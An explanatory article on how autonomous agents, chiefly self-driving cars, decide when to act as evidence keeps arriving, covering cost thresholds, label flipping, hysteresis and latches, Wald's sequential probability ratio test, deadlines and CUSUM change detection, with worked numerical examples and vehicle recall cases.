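# When an AI agent should commit to action while its beliefs keep changing

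## The problem: acting on a belief that may change in the next moment

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions without a person directing each one. Examples include driverless cars, collision-avoidance computers in aircraft, implanted defibrillators and language models that run commands on a computer. Such an agent often has to act before it has observed enough to know what it is facing, and it keeps receiving new observations while it acts.

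A car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) when its cameras pick up something indistinct 60 metres ahead. It may be a pedestrian, a bicycle, a plastic bag or a shadow. The software uses everything the sensors have recorded so far to assign a probability to each possibility, and these probabilities are the agent's *belief*. Many systems also report a single label for the object at each moment, called the *classification*, which is usually the most probable kind. Braking hard for a shadow is a *false alarm*, and braking too late or not at all for a pedestrian is a *miss*.

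At a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, and ignoring the short delay before the brakes take effect, the car needs 25 metres to stop. It can therefore hold its speed for another 35 metres, or 1.75 seconds, and still stop short of the object. The end of that interval is the *last useful moment*, the latest time at which starting to act can still prevent the harm. *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field*, from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes a safety constraint of this kind. The software keeps calculating the region of space and time that an emergency manoeuvre would occupy, and starts the manoeuvre no later than just before that region would meet an obstacle. According to the document, this constraint alone would not give a comfortable ride.

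### The one-shot threshold

Suppose the car must decide once, now, with no second look. Let p be the probability of a hazard, C_false the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Braking is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. Carrying on has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Braking is the cheaper choice when

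(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss,

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

With costs of 1 and 99, the threshold is 1%. At a 2% probability of a hazard, the expected cost is 0.98 for braking and 1.98 for carrying on, so the car should brake even though there is probably no hazard. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (Foo and Chang, 2026) derives the same formula for a clinician deciding whether to treat a patient who may be healthy. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that rationally refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

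Only the ratio of the two costs matters, but the designer has to measure both from the same baseline. Elkan found a well-known dataset on bank loans that didn't do this. It assigned a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash position is the same either way. Similarly, a hard stop jolts the passengers whether or not the pedestrian is real, so C_miss should be the extra cost of carrying on, compared with braking, when the hazard is real.

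The rule also depends on how well calibrated the probability is. A classifier is well calibrated if events it assigns a 1% probability happen about once in a hundred times. According to *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026), a fixed cost threshold no longer guarantees error rates when probabilities are overconfident. The risk is especially high with very low thresholds, where a classifier that outputs 0.5% when the true frequency is 3% can make the agent miss a justified stop. Elkan notes that naive Bayesian classifiers, a common family, rank examples in roughly the right order but tend to give estimates too close to 0 or 1. Elkan's remedy is to find the working threshold by experiment.

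An error in the costs can be just as harmful. On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo robotaxi hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley while pulling over at low speed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that had to coincide for such a collision, including a map without a hard road edge between the pole and the drivable surface and a low "damage score" from the perception software. If the damage score works as an estimate of C_miss, a low score raises the threshold for avoiding the pole. As C_miss approaches zero, the threshold approaches 100%, so the car would not avoid the pole even if the estimated probability that it was there were close to 100%.

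At a 1% threshold, up to 99 in 100 stops may be false alarms, which is tolerable only if false alarms do little harm. Some evidence on that comes from drivers of 2021 and 2022 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars, who complained to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), that their cars braked on clear highways, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which closed a four-year investigation covering 695,000 cars, describes typical slowdowns of 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds and no collisions. The agency cited a low demonstrated hazard but said that closing the investigation was not a finding that no defect exists. Those slowdowns were mild, and drivers typically overrode them with the accelerator, but a mistaken full emergency stop in dense traffic is more serious.

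US regulation limits both missed and unnecessary braking. *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a car to avoid touching the vehicle or pedestrian dummy ahead of it in a series of track tests. In a separate test with a harmless steel plate like those road crews lay over trenches, the system may not add 0.25 g or more of braking. Most manufacturers have until September 2029 to comply. In November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving that date to 2031. Its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, reports that current systems still struggle to avoid contact at high speed and in low light, and requests data on false-positive braking.

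### How a label can flip while the belief barely moves

The one-shot rule uses the probability of a hazard and doesn't need the object's label. Suppose the software gives 0.34 to "vehicle", 0.33 to "bicycle" and 0.33 to "other", so it labels the object "vehicle". In the next frame the probabilities are 0.33, 0.34 and 0.33, and the label becomes "bicycle". One frame later they are 0.33, 0.33 and 0.34, and the label becomes "other". The label has *flipped* twice, although no probability moved by more than 0.01 between frames. If each kind of object, given its position and speed, would be crossing the lane with probability 0.99, then the probability that something is crossing the lane is 0.99 in all three frames, far above a 1% threshold.

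The kind of object matters when it affects the forecast of motion. Say a vehicle in that position would enter the lane with probability 5%, a bicycle with 60% and anything else with 30%. If the top label changes from vehicle to bicycle to other, a planner that receives only that label uses 5%, then 60%, then 30%. A planner that weights the three forecasts by the probability of each label gets between 31% and 32% in every frame. Flips can also reflect a large change of belief, as when "bicycle" climbs from 5% to 90%, and a log of labels alone doesn't show whether the belief changed a little or a lot. Uber's test car in Tempe, Arizona, changed its label for a pedestrian several times in the seconds before it struck and killed her in 2018.

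Labels often flip in current vision software. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) tested three methods with a moving drone camera and found that between 16% and 29% of pixels changed label from one sampled frame to the next. The camera's own movement causes some of these changes, but correcting one method for it lowered its average over five scenes only from 30% to 26%.

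*Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (2026) scores a model's ability to locate something separately from its ability to identify it, in order to catch models that outline the right region but give it the wrong name. Consistent labels don't show that a model can do either. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study of traffic-sign recognition, defines a flip rate as the share of consecutive observations in which the label of one physical sign changes, and warns that a system that makes the same mistake every time has a flip rate of zero.

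Some developers therefore give the planner more than an object's category. Aurora (2021), which automates trucks, tags any measurement it cannot explain as a generic object and tracks it if it moves. In one of its demonstrations, a box falls from a pickup and the software cannot match it to a known category, but the vehicle still stops, based on the box's current and predicted position. In *TriO*, Sykora, Biswas and colleagues (2026) trained a model on camera, radar and laser data, without human labels, to separate any obstacle from the drivable surface. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes modules that exchange explicit objects and attributes along with learned embeddings, lists of numbers that can carry far more than a category.

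The belief that "something is there" is still uncertain. Occupancy networks, which estimate which small cells of the surrounding space are full, also flicker. *Deflickering Vision-Based Occupancy Networks through Lightweight Spatio-Temporal Correlation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that this flicker harms the decisions that follow. An obstacle detector also has to cope with things like exhaust, and Aurora gives the example of a car that stops suddenly for a cloud of it.

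### Evidence still arriving, room running out

The one-shot rule leaves out the option of looking again. An agent with that option needs a *stopping rule*, which determines from the evidence so far whether to act now or observe further. Foo and Chang write the choice as a comparison between two costs:

lowest expected cost from now on = the smaller of (cost of deciding now) and (cost of one more observation + lowest expected cost after it).

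A clinician should order another test only if the expected reduction in harm from wrong decisions outweighs the test's time, discomfort and expense. Foo and Chang analysed four sets of patient records and found that waiting for fuller information was worthwhile in some, but acting at an early or intermediate stage was better in others. The best time to act was therefore not always the stage with the most accurate model.

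If an agent's beliefs are coherent, its current probability equals the average of the probabilities it might hold after the next observation, weighted by how likely each one is. For example, if the current probability is 2% and the next frame will settle the matter, the probability will rise to 100% in two cases out of a hundred and fall to 0% in the other ninety-eight. The agent can therefore expect its probability to change, but not to be higher or lower on average. If a designer can predict that a reported probability will swing back a moment later, the software has failed to use information it already had.

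The main drawback of waiting for another observation is that the car uses up road it may need for braking. Suppose a clear view of the object will settle whether the car needs to brake, but with probability r it will come too late for braking to help. With the same costs of 1 and 99, waiting has an expected cost of r × p × 99. At p = 2% that is 1.98r, compared with 0.98 for braking now, so waiting is better if r is below about 49%. At p = 50% the expected cost is 49.5r for waiting and 0.5 for braking now, so the car should wait only if r is below about 1%. Under the one-shot rule, the car brakes immediately in both cases, because the rule has no term for time.

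The faster a vehicle moves, the less time it has to wait for better information. An early self-driving system from the engineer Ernst Dickmanns relied on cameras alone and needed several video frames to judge the distance of a car that had cut in ahead. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* calls this delay dangerous at autobahn speeds. At 130 km/h a car covers 3.6 metres in a tenth of a second. Aurora's *Seeing with superhuman clarity* (2026) argues for gaining time by detecting objects from further away. For an 80,000-pound truck at 65 mph, every extra 100 metres of detection range adds about 3.4 seconds.

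Changing course can also cause harm. If the belief wavers between 0.9% and 1.1%, an agent that applies the 1% threshold at every frame will brake, release the brakes and brake again. Drivers behind it cannot anticipate the next change, and each release leaves the car less road to stop in. *Reversal*, which replaces an action under way with its opposite, can be worse than either action alone. For example, a swerve to the left that turns into a swerve to the right may leave the car across both lanes. These risks are a reason for *commitment*, which means choosing an action and continuing it unless a stated condition for dropping it holds.

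### The devices designers use

Designers rarely solve the full waiting problem inside a moving machine. They add simpler devices to the threshold.

| Device | What it does | What ends it | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Withholds an action, or ignores an input, for a fixed period after a trigger | The clock | The hush button on a smoke alarm quiets it for several minutes |
| Hysteresis | Uses a higher threshold to start an action than to end it | The measured quantity drops below the lower threshold | An air conditioner starts at 25 °C and runs until the room is at 23 °C |
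| Latch | Holds a state once the system has entered it | A specific release condition | A tripped circuit breaker stays off until someone pushes the switch back |
| Reset | Discards accumulated evidence or memory | It is over at once, but new evidence has to build up from nothing | Zeroing a car's trip computer makes its average fuel figure swing wildly for the first few minutes |
| Graded action | Takes a mild, cheap, easily undone step before full commitment | Escalation or withdrawal as evidence comes in | A driver lifts off the accelerator when a ball rolls into the street |

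Suppression lasts for a fixed period, whatever the sensors detect, unless the designer adds an exception. It suits false alarms that are known to be brief. In the car example, suppressing braking for one second uses 20 of the 35 metres available before the last useful moment.

Hysteresis and latches both keep an action going through small changes in the measured quantity, but under hysteresis a large enough fall always ends the action, while a latch holds until its release condition occurs. A car that stops for a school bus needs a latch that holds it there until the lights stop flashing and the stop arm folds. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers cars that stopped for a school bus but drove on before that happened.

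Whether a reset does harm depends on what it discards. The US braking standard requires the system to return to its default mode each time the driver starts the car, with a narrow exception for off-road driving, so that a setting from an earlier trip does not carry over. A reset can do harm if it discards the recent track of an object that is still in front of the car, because the software must then work out again how the object is moving while the distance to it shrinks.

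Starting with a mild action can give an agent more time to decide. If the car in the example slows at 2 metres per second squared for the first second, it will be 41 metres from the object, travelling at 18 metres per second, and will need about 20 metres to stop. It can then wait until about 2.15 seconds after the first sighting to brake hard, instead of 1.75. The braking standard also includes a milder first step, a warning sound and light for the driver before the automatic braking. The agent still needs a rule for what to do after the mild step. In April 2026 an unoccupied Waymo car on a 40 mph road detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove into it. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles, describes the defect as slowing without stopping.

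### Memory in the belief and memory in the action

An agent has memory in its belief when earlier observations still affect its present probabilities. A child who ran behind a parked van two seconds ago is probably still there, although no camera shows her. An agent has memory in its action when what it is already doing affects what it does next, even when its belief is the same. An air conditioner's thermometer keeps no record of past temperatures, yet at 24 °C the machine may be running or idle, depending on which threshold the room crossed last. Foo and Chang's clinician has memory in belief but not in action. The risk estimate takes every earlier test into account, and the decision at each stage depends only on that estimate and the cost of continuing.

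Memory in the belief and memory in the action can each fail while the other works. In 2025 the robotaxi company Zoox issued a recall because, in rare circumstances, a stopped car could lose track of a person lying right beside it and drive off. This was a failure of memory in the belief. A latch on the stop might have kept the car still until the area around it was checked again, but it would not have restored the lost observation. Memory in the action can prolong a mistake. If a car latches a stop for a shadow, it stays stopped in a live lane even after its belief has been corrected.

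If an agent's belief took in all the evidence correctly and switching actions carried no penalty, the agent could choose afresh at every instant and would gain nothing by letting its previous action influence its next one. Switching does carry a penalty, which is the reason to use separate thresholds for starting and stopping an action.

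## Wald's sequential test: how much evidence to gather before acting

During the Second World War, the US Navy compared shell designs by firing them in pairs and recording which did better. The standard procedure was to fix the number of firings in advance, for example at 1,000, and judge the designs only at the end. Garret Schuyler, a Navy captain, objected that this wasted ammunition, because an experienced ordnance officer could often see after a few hundred rounds that a new design was clearly better or worse. He asked W. Allen Wallis, who directed the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, whether a mechanical rule could make the same judgment.

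Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020) quotes Wallis's account of what followed. Wallis and the economist Milton Friedman suspected that a test designed to stop early could beat one with a fixed sample size, but doubted that they could work out the mathematics quickly. They took the idea to Abraham Wald, a mathematician in the group, who was unenthusiastic. The next day Wald phoned to say that the idea made sense but that such tests would probably be less powerful than existing ones. A day later he phoned again to say that sequential tests were more powerful and that he could explain how to make them.

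The US government restricted the work during the war. Wald (1945) then published it in *Sequential tests of statistical hypotheses*. Alan Turing had independently developed a similar method at Bletchley Park to judge whether different Enigma messages belonged together, but his work stayed secret until the early 1980s.

### Comparing the cost of acting with the cost of looking again

Sequential analysis belongs to the theory of *optimal stopping*, which deals with when to stop observing and act. In the car example, let c be the cost of waiting for one more video frame, in the same units as C_false and C_miss. Let V(p) be the lowest expected cost from now on when the probability of a hazard is p. Then

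V(p) = min{ (1 − p) × C_false, p × C_miss, c + E[V(p′)] }.

The first two terms are the one-shot costs of braking and carrying on, and the third is the cost of looking at one more frame first. E[V(p′)] is the average of V over the probabilities p′ that the agent might hold after the next frame. If f₁(x) is the probability of observing x when there is a hazard and f₀(x) the probability when there isn't, Bayes' rule gives

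p′ = p f₁(x) / (p f₁(x) + (1 − p) f₀(x)).

The equation for V is a *Bellman equation*. V appears on both sides because the agent will face the same choice again after the next frame. If there is a last possible frame, a computer can solve the equation by working backwards from it. Otherwise, it can start with a guess for V and apply the right-hand side repeatedly until V stops changing.

Earlier frames affect the choice only through p. *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), MIT lecture notes, points out that the cost of past observations cannot be recovered, but the next observation may still be worth its cost. With no deadline, an agent at p = 30% therefore faces the same choice after 5 frames as after 50.

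The solution has two boundaries, and the agent keeps looking while p is between them. The expected loss from acting now is zero at p = 0, where carrying on is certainly right. It rises in a straight line to a peak at the one-shot threshold, where the two actions have the same expected loss, then falls in a straight line to zero at p = 1, where braking is certainly right.

Plotted against p, the expected cost of looking again is an arch. Any fixed plan for handling future frames has one expected cost if the hazard is real and another if it isn't, so its overall expected cost is a straight line in p. The best plan's cost at each p is the lowest of these lines, and the minimum of many straight lines can only bend downwards. At p = 0 and p = 1, the arch is at least c above the tent, which is the expected cost of acting now, because another frame costs c and cannot change a certainty. The arch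 can therefore dip below the tent only over a single stretch around the peak. The agent should look again if p is inside that stretch, brake if p is above it, and carry on if p is below it. If frames cost so much that the arch never dips below the tent, the agent should act at once by the one-shot rule.

The best-known result in optimal stopping, the 37% rule, solves a different problem, called the *secretary problem*. An employer interviews a known number of candidates in random order, must accept or reject each one immediately, and wants the best. With many candidates, the best policy is to reject about the first 37% and then accept the first one who is better than all the earlier ones. Each candidate is a new option that disappears once rejected, whereas the car can brake or carry on in every frame, and every frame gives evidence about the same object. If the car only watched for the first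 37% of its 1.75 seconds, it would not brake for 0.65 seconds, even for an unmistakable pedestrian.

### The sequential probability ratio test

Wald's *sequential probability ratio test* (SPRT) decides between two hypotheses, here "hazard" and "no hazard", by comparing a running sum with two fixed boundaries. Each observation x contributes its *log-likelihood ratio*, the logarithm of how much more probable x is with a hazard than without one. After n independent observations the sum is

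S = ln[f₁(x₁)/f₀(x₁)] + … + ln[f₁(xₙ)/f₀(xₙ)].

The designer chooses a false-alarm rate α and a miss rate β. After each observation the agent does one of three things:

- If S ≥ ln[(1 − β)/α], it stops and concludes that there is a hazard.
- If S ≤ ln[β/(1 − α)], it stops and concludes that there is none.
- Otherwise it takes another observation.

The boundaries come from a short argument. Let B be the upper boundary before taking the logarithm. Any sequence of observations that ends at or above B is at least B times as probable with a hazard as without one. Summing over all such sequences shows that the probability of a correct alarm, 1 − β, is at least B times the probability of a false alarm, α. So α is at most (1 − β)/B, and the same reasoning bounds β at the lower boundary.

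Wald treated these inequalities as equalities, which is exact only if the sum lands exactly on a boundary, and it usually overshoots. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024) notes that the approximate boundaries therefore don't give exactly the error rates the designer asked for, although common statistical software uses them. The boundaries ln(1/α) and ln β are slightly wider and guarantee both rates. With both rates set at 1%, they are ±4.605 instead of ±4.595.

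The sum does not include a prior, so the agent adds the logarithm of the prior odds to turn it into a belief. The SPRT therefore has the same form as the solution of the Bellman equation, with boundaries on the sum instead of on p. *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (2015) credits that Bayesian version to Arrow, Blackwell and Girshick in 1949. The prior matters a great deal when hazards are rare. If one stretch of road in a thousand contains a hazard, a test with 1% error rates produces about ten false alarms for every correct one.

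### A worked example with votes

Suppose each frame gives one vote, "hazard" or "no hazard", which is right with probability 0.7 whatever the other frames show. A vote for a hazard adds ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847 to the sum, and a vote against subtracts the same amount. With both error rates at 1%, the boundaries are ln 99 = 4.595 and −4.595, or a lead of 5.42 votes either way. Votes are whole, so the test stops when one side leads by 6.

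In this case the sum always lands exactly on the six-vote line, so the error rate has an exact formula. For a required lead of k, it is 1/(1 + (7/3)^k), which gives 0.62% for a lead of 6 and 1.43% for a lead of 5. The average length follows from *Wald's identity*, which says that the average final lead equals the average number of frames times the average change in the lead per frame. The final lead is 6 in the right direction 99.38% of the time and 6 in the wrong direction otherwise, for an average of 5.93. Each frame adds an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 to the lead, so the test takes 5.93/0.4 = 14.8 frames on average.

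| Rule | Average number of frames | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the first vote | 1 | 30% |
| Stop at a lead of 5 | 12.1 | 1.43% |
| Stop at a lead of 6 | 14.8 | 0.62% |
| Stop after six identical votes in a row | 24.7 | 1.26% |
| Take the majority of 31 frames | 31 | 0.95% |

A majority vote of fixed size needs 31 frames to bring the error rate below 1%, since with 29 frames the rate is 1.17%. It would need 37 frames to match the sequential test's 0.62%.

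A rule that waits for six identical votes in a row resets its count whenever the vote changes. Suppose the camera reports five votes for a hazard, one against and two more for. The lead is now 6, so the sequential test stops at the eighth frame, but the resetting counter is only at 2. On average, the resets add ten frames and double the error rate. Keeping the whole sum is right as long as the true state stays the same, but an agent needs a different test if the state may change midway.

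### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with error rates as low as the SPRT's needs fewer observations on average, whether the hazard is real or not. The MIT notes call the result unexpectedly strong, because one might have thought a test could be quicker in one case by being slower in the other.

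Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026), in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, calculated how much observation time the test saves when evidence arrives as a continuous noisy signal. With equal error rates, it cuts the average time by between 36% and 75% compared with a fixed-length test. The saving is 58.4% at an error rate of 1% and grows slowly as the error rate falls. Reaching 74% would require an error rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰. In the vote example, the test takes 14.8 frames instead of 37 for the same accuracy, a saving of 60%.

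In the driving problem, the two kinds of error are not equally serious, so their rates would normally differ. Doerks and colleagues show that the saving in the slower case can then shrink almost to nothing. With 10% false alarms and 0.1% misses, their formulas give a saving of 38% when there is no hazard and 76% when there is one. That imbalance suits a car, which is short of time only when there is a hazard.

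The theorem is about averages, so individual runs can be much longer than the average. In the vote example, 12% of runs end after six frames, the fewest possible, but about 5% take more than the 31 frames the majority vote would have taken.

The theorem also assumes that one of the two hypotheses is exactly true. If the object is so ambiguous that each vote is a coin toss, the lead takes 36 frames on average to reach 6, and one run in a hundred takes more than 140. *A computational approach to the Kiefer-Weiss problem* (2021) studies tests designed for this in-between case, using yes-or-no observations. It reports that the longest 1% of the SPRT's runs can exceed three to five times the fixed test's sample size. The alternative tests needed 1.3 to 1.5 times fewer observations than the fixed test even in the worst case, but were somewhat slower than the SPRT when one of the original hypotheses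 was true. Their advantage is limited because, in the in-between case, all of these tests are about equally likely to choose either answer.

One such alternative, Gary Lorden's 2-SPRT, adds a third hypothesis between the original two. It keeps two sums, each comparing the middle hypothesis with one of the originals, and stops when either original is implausible enough to reject. A long run of mixed votes therefore ends the test.

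For a similar reason, the boundaries can narrow over time even without a deadline. *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* considers an agent choosing between two options without knowing how different they are. If the evidence is still balanced after many observations, the options are probably close, so further observation is worth less and the agent should settle for a smaller lead.

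### Boundaries that narrow towards a deadline

The SPRT has no time limit, but the car must decide while acting can still help. If its camera delivers ten frames a second, it gets 17 frames in 1.75 seconds. The lead-of-6 test is still undecided after 17 frames in 29% of runs. If the car simply drove on in those cases, it would miss many real hazards.

With a deadline, the Bellman equation has to be solved backwards. After the last frame, the agent must choose between its two actions, so the "keep looking" region is empty. One frame earlier, looking again is worthwhile only if that frame could change the decision, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier frame, back to the start. Suppose that in the vote example both kinds of mistake carry the same loss, the two states are equally likely at first, and looking at 500 frames carries the same loss as one mistake. The best rule without a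 deadline is to stop at a lead of 6, but with a deadline the required lead falls as follows.

| Frames left | Lead needed to stop |
|---|---|
| 12 or more | 6 |
| 5 to 11 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 |

Counting explains the bottom rows. With three frames left and a lead of 3, even three contrary votes would produce only a tie, so there is no reason to wait for them. Further from the deadline, a reversal is possible but too unlikely to justify waiting for more frames.

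Here the boundaries converge on a probability of 50% because the two mistakes are equally bad. If missing a hazard is 99 times as bad as braking needlessly, they converge on the one-shot threshold of 1%. As the last useful moment approaches, the car therefore needs less and less evidence to commit either way. In the end, a 2% chance of a hazard is enough for it to brake, and any probability below 1% is enough for it to carry on.

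Frazier and Yu, in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines* (2007), proved that the region narrows in this way even when the deadline is uncertain, as long as its chance of arriving in the next instant, if it hasn't arrived yet, never falls over time. A car's deadline is uncertain because it depends on the road surface. If a wet road allows a deceleration of only 5 metres per second squared instead of 8, the car needs 40 metres to stop and has one second to decide instead of 1.75.

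The proof also requires that missing the deadline be at least as bad as guessing. If it is less bad, an agent may prefer to let the deadline pass, and Frazier and Yu note that the "keep looking" region may then widen. A designer who sets too small a penalty for a late decision can therefore get an agent that hesitates more as time runs out.

A deadline alone is no reason to act early. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (Clerico, Wegel and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that either raises an alarm or keeps observing, so it never has to declare that there is no hazard. The evidence is treated as the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against "no hazard" at fair odds. If there is no hazard, this wealth has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, so raising the alarm at 100 keeps the false-alarm rate within 1% however often the agent checks.

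They then attach a reward to the time of a correct alarm. If an alarm is worth the same at any point before the deadline and nothing afterwards, the problem of choosing between two exact hypotheses reduces to the classical test on a fixed number of observations. It can then be best to wait until the deadline and use all the data. If the reward decays exponentially, placing the same bet at every step is nearly optimal. A car that must stop within 60 metres has to decelerate at 3.3 metres per second squared if it brakes at once, and at 8 if it waits until the last useful moment, so a rule for when to brake should count the harder stop against waiting.

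### Repeated votes from correlated frames

Consecutive video frames usually show an object from almost the same angle in the same light, so an error in one frame is likely to recur in the next. Suppose the camera delivers 30 frames a second but the view changes only ten times a second, so each independent vote arrives three times. If the software still treats every frame as new evidence and stops at a lead of 6, that lead amounts to two independent votes. The error rate rises from 0.62% to 15.5%, and the test takes about 10 frames instead of 15. Starting from even odds, the software reports a probability of 99.4% for a conclusion that is right 84.5% of the time.

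In this simple case, the agent can count each triple as one vote, which means waiting for a lead of 18 frames. In general, it should calculate how probable the new frame is under each hypothesis, given all the earlier frames. If a frame was bound to look like the previous one under either hypothesis, its log-likelihood ratio is zero and it adds nothing to the sum. The bound on false alarms still holds when these conditional ratios are correct.

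The exact optimality result doesn't carry over to dependent observations, but a weaker one does. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), a review of the statistician T. L. Lai's work, describes his 1981 result on the 2-SPRT. If the average evidence per observation stabilizes quickly enough, the test's average length approaches the shortest possible as the permitted error rates approach zero. A car with 17 frames may be far from that limit.

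Ignoring dependence can also discard information. *Distributed Sequential Hypothesis Testing with Dependent Sensor Observations* (2019) simulated several sensors whose readings were correlated only when a signal was present, so the correlation was evidence of a signal. A test that multiplied the sensors' likelihoods as if they were independent missed 12.5% of signals and took 12.5 steps on average. A test that modelled the correlation missed 0.4% and took 2.6 steps, with about the same false-alarm rate.

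Some errors persist throughout the car's approach. If 5% of shadows on that stretch of road look like pedestrians from every angle, the agent will misread every frame of those shadows, and more frames will only make it more confident in its mistake. It would need a different source of evidence, such as a radar return.

### Likelihoods that the designer doesn't know

The SPRT's error rates depend on the accuracy of the likelihoods the designer supplies. In the vote example, the designer knows that each vote is right 70% of the time, but in fog the figure may drop to 60%. The same lead of 6 then gives an error rate of 8.1%, and the test takes 25 frames on average. Keeping errors below 1% in fog would require a lead of 12.

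One response is to use tests that make fewer assumptions. *Near-Optimal Non-Parametric Sequential Tests and Confidence Sequences with Possibly Dependent Observations* (2022) develops tests that don't require known likelihoods or independent data. In its experiments, a particularly conservative alternative, the empirical Bernstein test, tended to take almost ten times as long to reach a result. That delay may be acceptable in a long-running experiment, but not in a car with 1.75 seconds to decide.

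Machine-learning researchers have instead trained neural networks to estimate the likelihood ratios from examples. *Toward Asymptotic Optimality* (2023) updates this estimate with each new observation and uses the SPRT to decide when to stop. Other methods learn when to stop by comparing the risk of deciding now with the expected risk of continuing. *CC-AOS* (2026) trains one model to do this for a range of observation penalties and deadlines, which would suit a vehicle whose deadline for acting changes with its speed.

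These methods usually need the designer to assign a penalty to delay and to each kind of mistake. *Primal--Dual Alternating Neural Learning for Timely Classification with Performance Guarantees* (2026) instead lets the designer set a minimum share of true cases the system must catch and a limit on the resources it uses for observation. On simulated data, where the researchers could calculate the best possible rule, the learned rule came close to it. A car also meets conditions that its training data didn't include, so a network that learned its likelihood ratios in clear weather can make the same error in fog as the designer who assumed 70%.

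## Change detection: when the world itself may have changed

Wald's test assumes that the fact in question stays the same while the evidence comes in, but on a road it often changes. A pedestrian stands at the kerb for ten seconds, and most of the hundred frames from that time indicate "no hazard". Then a few in a row indicate "hazard". These may be noise while she is still standing there, or the first sign that she has stepped off. If she has stepped off, the earlier frames no longer describe the current situation.

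A plain running sum is slow to detect such a change. In the earlier example, each vote is right with probability 0.7 and the camera delivers ten frames a second. After 100 frames of clear road, the votes against a hazard lead by 40 on average. Once the pedestrian steps into the road, each frame reduces that lead by an average of 0.4, so the sum takes about 100 frames, or ten seconds, to get back to zero. Wald's lower boundary doesn't solve the problem either, because an agent that reaches it concludes that there is no hazard and stops looking.

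*Quickest change detection* is the problem of noticing a change quickly without raising too many false alarms. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, trace it to factory quality control. Walter Shewhart's control charts raised an alarm when a single measurement fell outside set limits. They didn't use earlier measurements, so they were simple to use but slow to reveal small changes. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed adding the measurements up instead.

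### Page's cumulative sum

Page's method, known as *CUSUM*, keeps one number, W, which starts at zero. After each observation x, the agent adds the log-likelihood ratio, and if the result is negative, it puts W back to zero:

W_new = max(0, W_old + ln[f₁(x)/f₀(x)]).

Here f₀ describes observations before the change and f₁ observations after it. The agent raises the alarm when W reaches a fixed threshold. This amounts to running Wald's test with the lower boundary at zero and restarting it each time the sum reaches that boundary.

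In the vote example, every step is one vote up or down. The table follows 13 frames with the alarm set at 6 votes.

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote for a hazard (+) or against (−) | − | − | + | − | − | + | + | − | + | + | + | + | + |
| Plain sum | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
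| CUSUM | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

CUSUM reaches the alarm threshold at frame 13, when the plain sum is only at 3. CUSUM always equals the plain sum's rise from its lowest point so far, which here was −3 at frame 5. That low point is also the best guess at when the change happened, so these votes suggest that the hazard appeared between frames 5 and 6. The single contrary vote at frame 8 lowers CUSUM by one but doesn't reset it.

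### Delay against the spacing of false alarms

An agent that watches a road all day will eventually raise a false alarm whatever threshold it uses, so the useful measure is the average time between false alarms. In the vote example, both this time and the average detection delay can be calculated exactly.

| Alarm height | Average delay after a hazard appears | Average spacing of false alarms |
|---|---|---|
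| 4 votes | 8.2 frames (0.8 seconds) | 115 frames (12 seconds) |
| 6 votes | 13.1 frames (1.3 seconds) | 687 frames (69 seconds) |
| 8 votes | 18.1 frames (1.8 seconds) | 3,820 frames (6.4 minutes) |
| 10 votes | 23.1 frames (2.3 seconds) | 20,900 frames (35 minutes) |
| 12 votes | 28.1 frames (2.8 seconds) | 113,900 frames (3.2 hours) |

Raising the threshold by one vote adds about 2.5 frames of delay but multiplies the spacing of false alarms by roughly 7/3, the odds that a vote is right. The delay therefore grows in proportion to the threshold, while the spacing grows exponentially. In the general form given by Veeravalli and Banerjee, a threshold of b in log-likelihood units gives a delay of roughly b divided by the average evidence per observation after the change, and a spacing of at least e^b. At 6 votes, this lower bound is 161 frames, well below the actual spacing of 687.

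Raising the alarm threshold greatly reduces false alarms for a small added delay, but the car may not have time for that delay. If a pedestrian steps out 60 metres ahead, the camera gets 17 frames before it is too late to brake usefully. With the threshold at 6 votes, the car misses that deadline one time in five and brakes unnecessarily about once a minute. With the threshold at 10, the average delay exceeds 17 frames. More accurate votes would reduce both the delay and the false alarms. If each vote were right 90% of the time, an alarm set at 6 votes would take 7 frames on average, and false alarms would occur about every 21 hours.

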